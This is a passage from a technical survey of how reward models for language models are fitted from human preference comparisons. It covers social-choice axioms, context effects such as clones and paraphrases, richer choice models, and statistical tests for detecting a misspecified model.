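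Because the length of the weight vector is limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. The first feature separates a from the other two candidates by about one unit, so putting almost all the weight on it makes two of the three comparisons much more probable. The features of b and c differ by only 0.1, so getting that pair right would barely improve the likelihood. The total negative log-likelihood is 1.34 at the fitted weights and 1.68 at the annotator's own weights, rescaled to length 1, even though the annotator's weights put every pair in the right order.

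Without the limit, the analyst could multiply the annotator's weights by a huge number and predict all three answers with near certainty. When several annotators disagree, their disagreement keeps the weights small without an explicit limit, because a large utility gap between two candidates fits the people who agree with it but gives very low probability to the answers of those who don't. The fitted weights then depend mainly on the pairs with large feature differences, which in the example with six candidates are all disputed.

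Analysts often cap or penalize large weights for other reasons. This imposes the same kind of budget, so it can reverse a preference even with only one annotator.

### Richer models and more even comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting a more flexible utility function does not guarantee either requirement in general. They keep the annotators' utilities linear and let the fitted utility be a polynomial of degree d. For any fixed d, they construct an example with three annotators and d(d + 1) + 2 candidates in which the fit violates both requirements. The example has eight candidates for quadratic utilities and 112 for polynomials of degree 10.

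Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width greater than one, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind language models.

The constructions add candidates until the model can no longer set each one's utility independently. For a fixed set of candidates, a model flexible enough to set each utility independently ranks them by Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences. More flexibility can therefore help, but no fixed amount is enough for every set of candidates.

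Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. With linear utility, an annotator's choice between two candidates depends only on the direction of the difference between the candidates' features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fit satisfies Pareto optimality for all possible pairs, including those nobody compared, if the comparisons cover every direction equally, all differences have the same length, and at least two annotators have weights that point in different directions.

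The proof relies on the data being distributed the same way in every direction. The loss for each annotator then depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that annotator's weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. This would lower the loss for every annotator, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

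An analyst can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each feature difference before fitting. The guarantee also holds for unequal lengths if they follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and every annotator. But Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the lengths depend on the direction and Pareto optimality fails, even though the directions are evenly spread. Covering every direction is much harder when a reward model has thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, but leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

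Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data. The fitted weights are a compromise between the annotators' weights, while majority consistency can require the analyst to follow the larger group's preferences entirely.

### Rules based on majority votes

Another option is to replace the annotators' individual answers about each pair with a single vote for the majority's choice, then fit the model as usual. Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. But it fails Pareto optimality, as does every other linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

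A rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can't distinguish a unanimous preference from one held by 51% of annotators. Sometimes no weight vector produces the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which, whichever pairs the rule reverses, some group of annotators with the same majority preferences is unanimous on one of those pairs.

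Their solution is to give the rule the unanimous preferences as well. The rule fills the ranking from the top, using each candidate's *Copeland score*, the number of rivals that the candidate beats by majority vote. At each position, it picks the highest-scoring candidate that some weight vector can put there, given the positions already filled and all the unanimous preferences. A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that can be solved quickly, can check whether such a weight vector exists.

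This rule satisfies both requirements and two others. It ranks a candidate first if most annotators do, and a winner never loses its place because someone moves it up their ranking. To apply the rule, an analyst needs to know which candidate the majority prefers in every pair and whether the preference is unanimous. Preference datasets rarely contain this information, so the analyst would have to estimate it from samples or from a model fitted to each annotator.

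In the example with six candidates, the rule returns the full ranking shared by the three annotators with weights (1, 3), even though the other two annotators disagree with it on 14 of the 15 pairs. This follows directly from majority consistency rather than from a flaw in this particular rule.

### Measuring the distance from linearity

The Copeland-based rule also assumes that each annotator's ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. They add an adjustment to each candidate's utility, called *slack*:

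r(c) = θ·φ(c) + ε(c).

With enough slack, the model can produce any ranking, so a linear program finds the least it needs. The program chooses the weights and the adjustments ε(c) to minimize total slack, which is the sum of the absolute values of ε(c). For every pair in which the majority prefers a to b, r(a) − r(b) must be at least some margin η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise larger weights could replace the slack.

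In the earlier example, the short, medium and long answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and people rank the medium answer first and the short one last. With a margin of 1, the smallest total slack is 1.5. The weight on length is 0.5 and the medium answer gets an adjustment of 1.5, so the utilities are 0, 2 and 1.

If the majority's preferences contain cycles, the conditions contradict each other, so some must be dropped. The researchers order the candidates by how many rivals beat them, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that contradicts this order. This never removes a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to every candidate that beats a, so b has more defeats and comes later.

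The total slack is a useful measure only relative to the margin and the scale of the features. It shrinks along with the margin, so with a margin of 0.00001 the three answers would need a slack of only 0.000015, although their ranking would be no closer to linear. A positive slack also does not prove that the ranking isn't linear, because the chosen margin may be larger than any permitted weights can achieve.

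Slack also belongs to individual candidates, so it can't help score a new response. Only the linear part can do that, and it may violate the requirements that the full model satisfies. A second linear program therefore minimizes

Σ |ε(c)| + λ Σ max(0, η − θ·(φ(a) − φ(b))),

subject to the same conditions. The second sum runs over the retained majority preferences and penalizes the linear part for each one it fails to satisfy by the margin. A larger λ puts more weight on this penalty.

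Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for public deliberation. They sampled 500 groups, described each statement with 768 features, and counted how many preferences the linear part of each model reversed.

| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous | Other majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
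| Second linear program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

The second program's overall rate is 16.12 percentage points lower than Bradley-Terry's, a reduction of about 92%. But this comparison uses the same preferences as the fitting, and a model with 768 weights can match many of them by chance when there are at most 3,000. The results don't show how well the weights would predict a new group's preferences.

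The comparison also favors the linear programs, because they are fitted to the majority's choices and the table measures agreement with those choices. Bradley-Terry is fitted to the individual votes, including the minority's. A fairer test would also have included a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the majority's choices.

### Do real reward models violate these axioms?

Xiao and colleagues argue that the violations are less of a problem in practice, because usually only one annotator labels each pair. They prove that in that case a Bradley-Terry model with free utilities satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a response first if it beats all the others. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite the negative theorems.

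However, the "majority" in this theorem is the one person who labeled the pair. If a different random annotator from the 55% and 45% groups labels each pair, B always beats C, but A beats both B and C only 30% of the time. In another 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the fitted utilities are equal. In the remaining 45%, B comes first. The theorem holds in every case, but the model usually fails to recover the ranking that the majority of the population supports. A reward model that shares weights across many similar prompts effectively averages over annotators again.

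Xiao and colleagues call the result "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with the majority's choice. With free utilities, this ranks responses by their Copeland scores and satisfies both axioms, but Ge and colleagues proved that it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality when utility is linear.

More fundamentally, an AI developer may not want what these axioms require. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that differences between voting and RLHF affect how we should interpret the classic theorems. Hollender and Kraiczy question majority consistency in particular. When one group grows from 49% to 51% of annotators, a rule that satisfies this axiom can switch abruptly from the other group's ranking to that group's, although a gradual change might be more reasonable.

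A language model also doesn't have to give everyone the same response. Xiao and colleagues propose that it give each response in proportion to the size of the group that favors it. In the first example, it would give A 55% of the time and B 45%. A policy that picks responses with probability proportional to exp(fitted utility) would instead give B 55%, A 33% and C 12%, although nobody likes C best.

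These objections apply much less to Pareto optimality. It is hard to defend a model that ranks c above c′ when everyone prefers c′, if both were options and the annotators understood them. The theorems don't show how often this happens, because they use candidates chosen to make the fit fail.

In the deliberation data, linear Bradley-Terry reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences, about a tenth of its rate for other majority preferences. Some of those reversals may not be mistakes, because five people answering at random would all agree on one pair in 16. Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows.

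Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider the axiom most relevant when a few written principles replace annotators, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, where a language model compares responses using those principles. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response can easily be better than another on all three, and a linear reward model can still score it lower.

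## What happens when the other options in a subset affect the choice?

Suppose half of users prefer response A to response B, and the other half prefer B. An annotation tool shows them A, B, and A′, a paraphrase of A. The users who prefer B still choose it, and the rest split evenly between A and A′, so B gets 50% of the choices and A and A′ get 25% each. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding A′ doubled the odds of B against A.

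The Plackett-Luce model attributes the difference between B's and A's shares to utility. It fits all three shares exactly by giving B a utility ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than A's. It then predicts that B would beat A in 67% of direct comparisons, but the true figure is 50%. More choices from the same three responses would only make the estimate of 0.69 more precise.

### When a larger subset reverses the majority

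Near-duplicates can also make the fitted model rank the less popular option first. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another. If a subset contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular ones get 30% of the choices each and the less popular one gets 40%. The fitted utility of the less popular kind is then higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, although it would lose a direct comparison by 60% to 40%.

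They prove a result for a reward model that gives one utility to each of two kinds of response. With unlimited data, the model ranks a kind lower if the share of people who like it is smaller than its average share of the responses in subsets that contain both kinds. In pairs, that average share is always one half, so the model ranks the majority's choice first. In larger subsets, it depends on how the developer generated the responses. If a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, subsets of four that contain both kinds are 66% popular responses on average, so the reward model ranks the popular kind lower even if 60% of people like it. A language model that already writes mostly popular responses therefore raises the support they need to rank first.

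Xu and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each training question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50% because the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. This fits the theory, since the annotators chose GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time, but those answers made up 75% of the options.

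Larger subsets give more information per question, but using that information requires a stronger assumption about how people choose. If the assumption is wrong, the ranking can depend on which responses the developer showed together. Showing only pairs avoids this problem but gives up the extra information.

Asking for full rankings can help if the analyst uses rank breaking. Suppose the people who like A rank both A and A′ above B, and everyone else ranks both below B. B is then ahead of A in exactly half of the rankings, so rank breaking recovers the tie. Fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood instead gives B a 44% chance of beating A, because everyone who picks A or A′ first picks the other one second, which lowers B's estimated utility. Rank breaking doesn't help with winner-only feedback, because B then wins two-thirds of the extracted pairs between A and B.

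### Duplicates in the pool of candidates

Duplicates can change the ranking even when annotators see only two responses at a time. Suppose P beats Q in 60% of comparisons, P beats R in 55%, and Q beats R in 70%. If all pairs are equally common, P wins 57.5% of its comparisons and Q wins 55%, so a Bradley-Terry model with free utilities ranks P first. If we add an exact copy of R, Q's average rises to 60% because Q does better against R than against P, while P's average falls to 56.7%, and the model ranks Q first. The copy changes the mix of comparisons but not anyone's preferences, and the mix matters here because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit these win rates.

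A new candidate can change the choice without being an exact copy of an existing one. In the earlier example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, red beats blue although most people prefer blue, and everyone ranks the third option, green, directly below red. In a simulation, the policy trained by RLHF almost always chose red when green was available and blue when it wasn't. The paper's alternative is a *maximal lottery*, which picks candidates at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery can beat it in majority comparisons. It chose blue in both cases.

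*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines a weaker requirement, *robustness to approximate clones*. Under this requirement, the change in fitted utilities from adding a new candidate should shrink to zero as that candidate gets closer to an existing one. The paper proves that maximum likelihood with a penalty on large utilities fails this requirement, even when the observed win rates equal the true ones.

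Their solution is to give each candidate a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible candidates that lies closer to y than to any other candidate in the data. The fit then minimizes

−Σ w(y) w(y′) p(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where p(y ≻ y′) is the share of comparisons that y wins against y′. In the example with P, Q and R, the two copies of R would share its original weight, and P would return to first place.

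Near-copies can split their weight unevenly. Procaccia and colleagues place three candidates at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth at (0.9, 1) gives the new candidate a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of its neighbor at (1, 1) to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not far from the neighbor's original 0.375. The researchers prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's utility changes only gradually with distance.

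Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard likelihood, but the scores stayed roughly the same under the weighted likelihood. They built this case to show the problem and make no claim about how common it is.

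The method also depends on how the analyst measures distance. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in a text embedding but have opposite meanings. An odd response far from all the others gets a large weight, whether or not it should.

Xu and colleagues describe a related problem in *inclusive learning*, a training method that uses the log-probability of a response as its utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and annotators compare one phrasing of each. Training makes each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. If the first idea has ten phrasings and the second has 100, the language model expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Long messages usually have more equivalent phrasings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor long messages.

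### Modeling the effect of the other options

Vote splitting between similar options is one of several known context effects. In the *attraction effect*, adding an inferior version of an option makes the original more popular. In the *compromise effect*, people favor an option because it lies between two extremes. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models, each describing a different group of people, can explain vote splitting but not the attraction effect, because adding an option never raises another option's share in any group.

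Several models with a fixed formula allow context effects. The table gives each model's number of parameters for n candidates with d known features, and for an example with 100 candidates and ten features.

| Model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, linear utility | d | 10 |
| Plackett-Luce, free utilities | n − 1 | 99 |
| Context-dependent model | n(n − 1) − 1 | 9,899 |
| Context-dependent model of rank r | 2nr | 400 (r = 2) |
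| Linear context logit | d² + d | 110 |
| Salient features | d, plus the number of features used | 11 |
| Partial order with K scores per candidate | nK | 200 (K = 2) |

### Effects between pairs of candidates

The *context-dependent model*, which Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, introduced, has a number u(y, z) for the effect of each candidate z on each candidate y. The utility of y in a subset S is the sum of these effects:

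r(y, S) = Σ u(y, z), summed over every other candidate z in S.

Choice probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y, S)), as in the Plackett-Luce model. To handle the paraphrases, we can set u(A, A′) and u(A′, A) to −ln 2 and all other effects to zero. Each paraphrase then lowers the other's utility, and the model correctly predicts 50% for B in the subset of three and a tie in every pair. But adding up the effects is only an approximation. If the subset also contains a second paraphrase of A, with the same effect of −ln 2 between each pair of them, the model predicts 57% for B, although B's true share would still be 50%.

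Seshadri and colleagues prove that the analyst can't learn these effects from subsets of a single size, because different values of u always fit the data equally well. If the analyst sees only choices from A, A′ and B together, they can't tell whether B is better or the paraphrases are taking votes from each other. Adding direct comparisons between the responses would distinguish the two explanations.

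With 100 candidates, the full model has nearly 10,000 parameters. The low-rank version uses fewer by giving each candidate two short vectors, one for how it responds to other candidates and one for how it affects them. Seshadri and colleagues tested both versions on surveys of how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travel to work (5,029 choices) and to a shopping center (3,157 choices). They could confidently reject independence in both surveys. Both versions predicted held-out choices better than the Plackett-Luce model and mixtures of such models, and the low-rank version did best.

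This model has no single ranking. In a pair, y is usually chosen over z if u(y, z) is greater than u(z, y), and these preferences can form a cycle. An analyst who needs a ranking has to pick a reference subset, such as the full set of candidates.

*Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) applies the same formula to each successive choice in a ranking. On data that included elections, sushi preferences and Nascar races, its model assigned a much higher probability to held-out rankings than the Plackett-Luce model did. Both models predicted first place about equally well, and the improvement came from the later places. One likely reason is that the first choice in a full ranking is always made from the same set of candidates, so free utilities can already match how often each candidate is chosen first.

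### Effects between features

The context-dependent model can't score a new candidate, because it has no effects for that candidate. The *linear context logit*, which Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, proposed, solves this by letting the weights depend on the average features of the subset, written φ̄(S):

r(y, S) = (θ + Mφ̄(S))·φ(y).

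Each entry of the matrix M is the effect of one feature's average over the options in the subset on the weight of another feature. In a restaurant example, a higher average price makes people care more about the wine list and less about fast service. As with ordinary linear utility, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum.

This model can also reproduce the effect of the paraphrases. If a single feature equals 1 for A and A′ and −1 for B, setting θ to zero and M to −1.04 gives the tie in pairs and the 50% share for B in the subset of three. With a second paraphrase of A, the same values give B 49%, close to the correct 50%.

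The table compares ordinary linear utility with the linear context logit on four datasets. The first two columns of results give the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the chosen option, after fitting to all the data. The last two give, for held-out data, the average share of the other options that each model ranked above the chosen one, so lower is better.

| Choices | Probability, linear | Probability, context | Ranked above, linear | Ranked above, context |
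|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 14.0% | 14.2% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Hotels on Expedia | 4.8% | 4.8% | 38.6% | 38.0% |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 20.4% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| New contacts on MathOverflow | 2.6% | 3.0% | 13.7% | 11.3% |

The largest improvement in probability is misleading. In the car data, people seemed to like trucks more when the subset contained more trucks. This led Tomlinson and Benson to look up the original survey, which had offered each household vehicles similar to the one it planned to buy next. People who wanted trucks had therefore seen more trucks. Expedia's search results may also reflect what each user wants.

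The sushi data don't have this problem, because the survey gave each person ten randomly selected kinds. People who saw more oily sushi were more averse to oiliness (p = 0.0000015), but allowing for context effects did not improve predictions on held-out data. This is the cleanest evidence in the table, and it suggests a context effect can be real but too small to matter much for prediction.

Whether a single ranking exists depends on M. In a pair, the average features are halfway between the two candidates, and if M is symmetric, the utility gap simplifies to

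θ·(φ(y) − φ(y′)) + ½(φ(y)ᵀMφ(y) − φ(y′)ᵀMφ(y′)).

This is the difference between two quadratic utilities, so the pairwise preferences follow a single ranking. We therefore can't tell from pairs alone whether there is such a context effect or the utility is just not linear in the features. If M is not symmetric, as in the restaurant example, the pairwise preferences can form cycles. In larger subsets, the order of the options can change with the average features whether or not M is symmetric.

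### Comparing only the features that stand out

Context can matter even in a pair, if people concentrate on the features that differ most. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, model this by including only some features in each comparison:

P(y beats y′) = σ(Σ θₖ(φₖ(y) − φₖ(y′))), summed over the t features that differ most between y and y′.

The analyst chooses t using validation data. The model assumes that people would use every feature if they could rank all the candidates at once, so the correct ranking is by θ·φ(y). Pairwise choices could contradict this ranking, for example, if all the weights were 1 and people used only one feature.

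| Candidate | Features | Utility | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | Beats b on the first feature |
| b | (0, 3, 2) | 5 | Beats c on the second feature |
| c | (2, 0, 4) | 6 | Beats a on the third feature |

The choices form a cycle, but the model still has a single ranking: c, b, a. This ranking comes from an assumption, and pairwise data alone can't show that people would rank the candidates this way.

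Bower and Balzano could check the assumption on data about the shapes of US legislative districts, because people had both compared pairs of districts and ranked longer lists by how compact the districts looked. The researchers trained models on 5,150 comparisons and measured how well the resulting rankings agreed with people's longer ones. The salient-feature model did better than the ordinary linear model on six of seven test sets. Averaged over all seven, it ordered about 67% of pairs the same way as an individual's ranking, compared with 60% for the linear model. However, the comparisons covered only 94 distinct pairs, so this is a small test for a model with 27 features. On a second dataset, of shoe comparisons, the two models were about equally accurate.

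### Leaving some candidates unranked

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every pair of candidates has an order. Each candidate gets K scores, and y ranks above y′ only if it is higher on all K. If neither is higher on all K, the two are *incomparable*. In the simplest version, a person's ranking is a random draw from all the complete rankings that agree with this partial order. With K = 1, this version reduces to the Plackett-Luce model.

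The partial order can produce an attraction effect. Suppose A ranks above C, and B is incomparable with both. People choose A and B equally often when shown only those two. Adding C gives three possible rankings, A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C, so A comes first two-thirds of the time. But the simplest version can't reproduce the way paraphrases split one option's share. If A, its paraphrase A′ and B are all incomparable, each comes first a third of the time.

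Li and colleagues also let different groups of people have different partial orders. They fitted the model to 1,380 pairwise judgments of short sounds, in which about 80% of the 46 listeners had given circular preferences. They measured predictive fit with WAIC, where lower is better. Their model scored 1,594, compared with 2,047 for a mixture of Plackett-Luce models and 3,182 for a mixture based on the Mallows model, another standard ranking model. Random guessing would score 1,913, better than either mixture, so these gaps exaggerate the model's advantage. Each judgment compared only two sounds, so the gain can't come from effects of a third option.

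In a second dataset, 111 people in Ghana ranked sweet potato varieties in small sets. A model with several partial orders again predicted the rankings better than a model with only one, with a WAIC of 314 compared with 388. The fitted partial orders were close to complete rankings, with few varieties left incomparable, so Li and colleagues were surprised that such a complex model predicted better.

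## How can a wrong model be detected?

Richer models need more data, so before switching to one, an analyst needs evidence that the simple model is wrong and some idea of which assumption failed. Training loss and accuracy on held-out comparisons, which most analysts check first, give little information about either.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that the average loss is the entropy of the annotators' answers plus the model's misfit. The analyst sees only the total. In the example with three answer lengths, the model fitted to equally common pairs has a loss of 0.65, of which 0.51 is entropy and 0.14 is misfit. A model with no misfit would have the same loss if the better answer won only about 64% of the time. Accuracy doesn't separate entropy from misfit either, and held-out comparisons from the same source have the same mix of pairs that produced the error.

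A baseline makes the loss more informative. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, a 2026 paper on AI judges, compares the held-out loss of a Bradley-Terry model with that of a baseline built from each pair's win rates. If the Bradley-Terry model predicts worse, its assumptions are suspect. The baseline needs many comparisons of each pair, because with only a few it is so noisy that even a wrong model can beat it.

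Analysts seldom check their assumptions, at least in the fields that have been surveyed. For *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* (Jones, Barnett and Vagenas, 2025), 40 statisticians reviewed 95 health papers that used linear regression. Linearity needed checking in 83 of the papers, but only 15 (18%) reported doing so, and only two examined the model's errors for signs of a curve. None of the 95 reported checking all four standard assumptions, though some researchers may have made checks they did not report. The survey did not cover preference learning, but Singh and Davidov (2026) write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that analysts rarely verify that paired comparisons fit a single utility scale.

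### Compare observed and predicted win rates

The simplest check compares the model's predictions with the observed win rates, without fitting another model. For a pair that annotators compared n times, the analyst subtracts the predicted win rate q from the observed one and divides by the standard error, √(q(1 − q)/n). In the example with three lengths, after 20 comparisons of b with c, the observed rate would typically be about three standard errors from the prediction.

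When pairs rarely repeat, the analyst has to pool similar ones, and the result depends on how they are grouped. The table shows how often the longer answer wins.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 88% | 60% |
| b and c | 27% | 60% |
| Both of these pairs pooled | 57% | 60% |
| a and c | 73% | 70% |

The widely used Hosmer-Lemeshow test groups cases by predicted probability. In this example, it would put the first two pairs in the same group, where their large errors almost cancel because they have opposite signs. Detecting the remaining gap of three percentage points would take more than 1,000 comparisons. Grouping by a feature, such as the average length of the two answers, separates the pairs, so the errors no longer cancel and can be detected.

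Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, measured this weakness in simulations of medical risk models, which use the same logistic curve. With 1,000 patients, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test detected a U-shaped effect, a threshold or a missing interaction in 16% to 28% of datasets when they tested the model on its training data. Their procedure, which also tests squares, products and flexible curves in the individual features, detected these faults in 83% to 100% of datasets.

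The training data also cannot show whether the fitted utility gaps are too large or too small overall. Maximum likelihood sets the sum of (outcome − predicted probability) × feature difference to zero for every feature. The fitted utility gap is a weighted sum of these feature differences, so the sum of (outcome − predicted probability) × utility gap is zero too. Detecting overconfidence therefore requires new comparisons.

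### Add squares and products

An analyst can test for a curve or an interaction by adding squared features and products of features, refitting the model, and checking whether the new weights differ from zero by more than chance would explain. In the example with three answers, squared length gets a weight of −1.5 when it is added, and the model then matches every win rate.

Adding every square and pairwise product of the features to the model becomes impractical when there are thousands of features. The *Ramsey RESET test*, which Kitch and Shah describe, instead adds powers of the model's fitted values. For pairwise comparisons, the analyst can add the square of each candidate's fitted utility as one extra feature. With 4,096 features, this adds one weight instead of 8.4 million. Adding the cube of the fitted utility gap similarly tests the link function, because it allows the curve to be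 steeper or flatter than the logistic curve for large gaps.

Kitch and Shah point out that a RESET test can reject a linear model without showing what should replace it. The test can also miss an interaction that raises the utility of some candidates and lowers that of others with the same fitted utility. Testing specific products of features finds such interactions, but only if the analyst thinks of them and has recorded the features involved.

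Running many tests also produces false alarms. When Ebrahim and colleagues tested a correct model for several kinds of fault without correcting for the number of tests, they wrongly found at least one fault in 10% to 18% of datasets. A standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, solved the problem.

### Refit after reweighting the pairs

If the model is correct, the true weights give the best fit for every mix of pairs. The analyst can test this by multiplying each comparison's log-likelihood by a number that depends on the pair, which changes the mix, and then refitting. The multiplier must not depend on which option won, because weighting by outcome biases the estimates even when the model is correct.

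Suppose the pairs in the example with three lengths are equally common. Counting each comparison of b with c 2.4 times and every other comparison 0.3 times imitates a dataset in which 80% of comparisons are between b and c. This moves the fitted weight from 0.43 to −0.31. With only 1,000 comparisons, that change is about 14 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Because both fits use the same data, the analyst should estimate the standard error of the change by resampling the comparisons and repeating both fits on each resample.

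Reweighting the comparisons and refitting the model can reveal many faults, including missing curves, wrong links and preferences that no utility fits, without the analyst having to guess the fault in advance. It doesn't identify which fault is present, and a change in the fitted weights may be harmless. If a wrong link multiplies all the fitted weights by the same positive number, the ranking stays the same, so the analyst should compare the rankings as well as the fitted weights. Giving more weight to comparisons between the leading candidates is sensible, since their order usually matters most.

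This method can't make up for pairs that nobody compared. Rare pairs are also a problem, because their large multipliers make the new fit depend on a handful of answers.

### Look for cycles

An analyst can also test whether any utility function fits, whatever the features. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat preferences as flows between candidates. If X(i, j) is the log-odds that i beats j, the *curl* around three candidates is

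X(i, j) + X(j, k) + X(k, i).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds around any loop multiply to 1, so the curl is always zero.

In the earlier example with P, Q and R, P beats Q in 60% of comparisons, Q beats R in 70%, and P beats R in 55%. The curl is 0.405 + 0.847 − 0.201 = 1.05. Counting cycles would not reveal the problem, because P usually beats Q and R, and Q usually beats R.

The *Hodge decomposition* separates the part of the log-odds that utilities can explain from the part they can't. Fitting utilities to the log-odds by least squares gives 0.20 for P, 0.15 for Q and −0.35 for R. The remainder is a circular flow of 0.35 from each candidate to the next. This is more than six times the utility gap between P and Q, so their order is unreliable. P and Q lead R by 0.55 and 0.50, which are both larger than the circular flow.

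With more candidates, the remainder splits into a *curl* part, which contains inconsistencies around triangles, and a *harmonic* part, which contains inconsistencies around longer loops that the triangles don't explain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the curl part is large and the harmonic part is small, the ranking may reliably order candidates that are far apart in it but not close neighbors. If annotators have compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero.

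Random variation produces some curl even when the model is right. Singh and Davidov therefore add up the squared differences between the observed and fitted gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons, and derive how large this total would be by chance. Their main results are for numerical scores, but they discuss an extension to win-or-lose data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, another 2026 paper, tests a weaker property, that the majority's preferences contain no cycles. If this property holds, some utility function ranks every pair as the majority does, but the Bradley-Terry model may still be wrong.

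The example with three answer lengths passes the curl test perfectly because a utility function exists, even though it isn't linear in length. A wrong link function can produce curl even when the fitted ranking is right.

### Compare groups of annotators

If the data show who made each comparison, the analyst can fit the model separately to each group of annotators, such as experts and ordinary users. The analyst can then shuffle the group labels among the annotators many times, refitting each time, to see how much the fits would differ by chance.

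Groups with the same tastes can have different weights. If one group's weights are (1, 2) and another's are (0.5, 1), both rank candidates the same way, but the second group's choices are noisier. For their weights to be comparable, the groups also need to have judged the same mix of pairs. In the example with three lengths, two groups with identical preferences could get weights of 0.43 and −0.31 because one of them compared b with c more often.

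This check can help explain a cycle. If the combined data contain a cycle but the data from each group do not, the groups probably disagree with each other. But the check can't find disagreements that cut across the recorded groups, such as those between experts who apply different standards.

### Compare fits on different subsets

Checking for the influence of other options requires choices from subsets of different sizes, or at least from subsets of three or more. The economists Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden proposed fitting the model to all choices from a set, then removing one option, dropping everyone who chose it, and refitting. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, both fits estimate the same weights. With θ_F and V_F for the full fit's weights and covariance matrix, and θ_R and V_R for the restricted fit's, the test statistic is

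(θ_R − θ_F)ᵀ (V_R − V_F)⁻¹ (θ_R − θ_F).

In large samples, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution if the model is correct. The analyst can also compare the model fitted to pairs with the model fitted to larger subsets. The table shows the results of both versions for the three answer lengths, assuming unlimited data.

| Choices used | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|
| Equally common pairs | 0.43 |
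| Best of all three | 0.23 |
| Best of all three, without those who chose c | 2 |
| Best of all three, without those who chose b | 0.5 |
| Best of all three, without those who chose a | −1 |

A correct model would give the same weight in every row. With 1,000 pairwise comparisons and 1,000 choices from all three answers, the difference between 0.43 and 0.23 would be about 3.5 standard errors.

However, the choices in this example satisfy independence exactly. The weights differ because the model lacks squared length, so a failed test doesn't prove that other options influence people's choices. Repeating the test with a free utility for each answer distinguishes a missing feature from an effect of the other options. For the three lengths, every fit then gives utilities of 0, 2 and 1. For response A, its paraphrase A′ and response B, the fits still differ, because B's utility equals A's when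 annotators compare only those two but is 0.69 higher when they see all three.

The standard formulas for these tests are also unreliable. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews simulations in which such tests often rejected independence when it was true, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it when it was false. Instead of relying on the chi-squared approximation, an analyst can simulate many datasets from the fitted model and see how large the test statistic usually gets.

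### How much data a test needs

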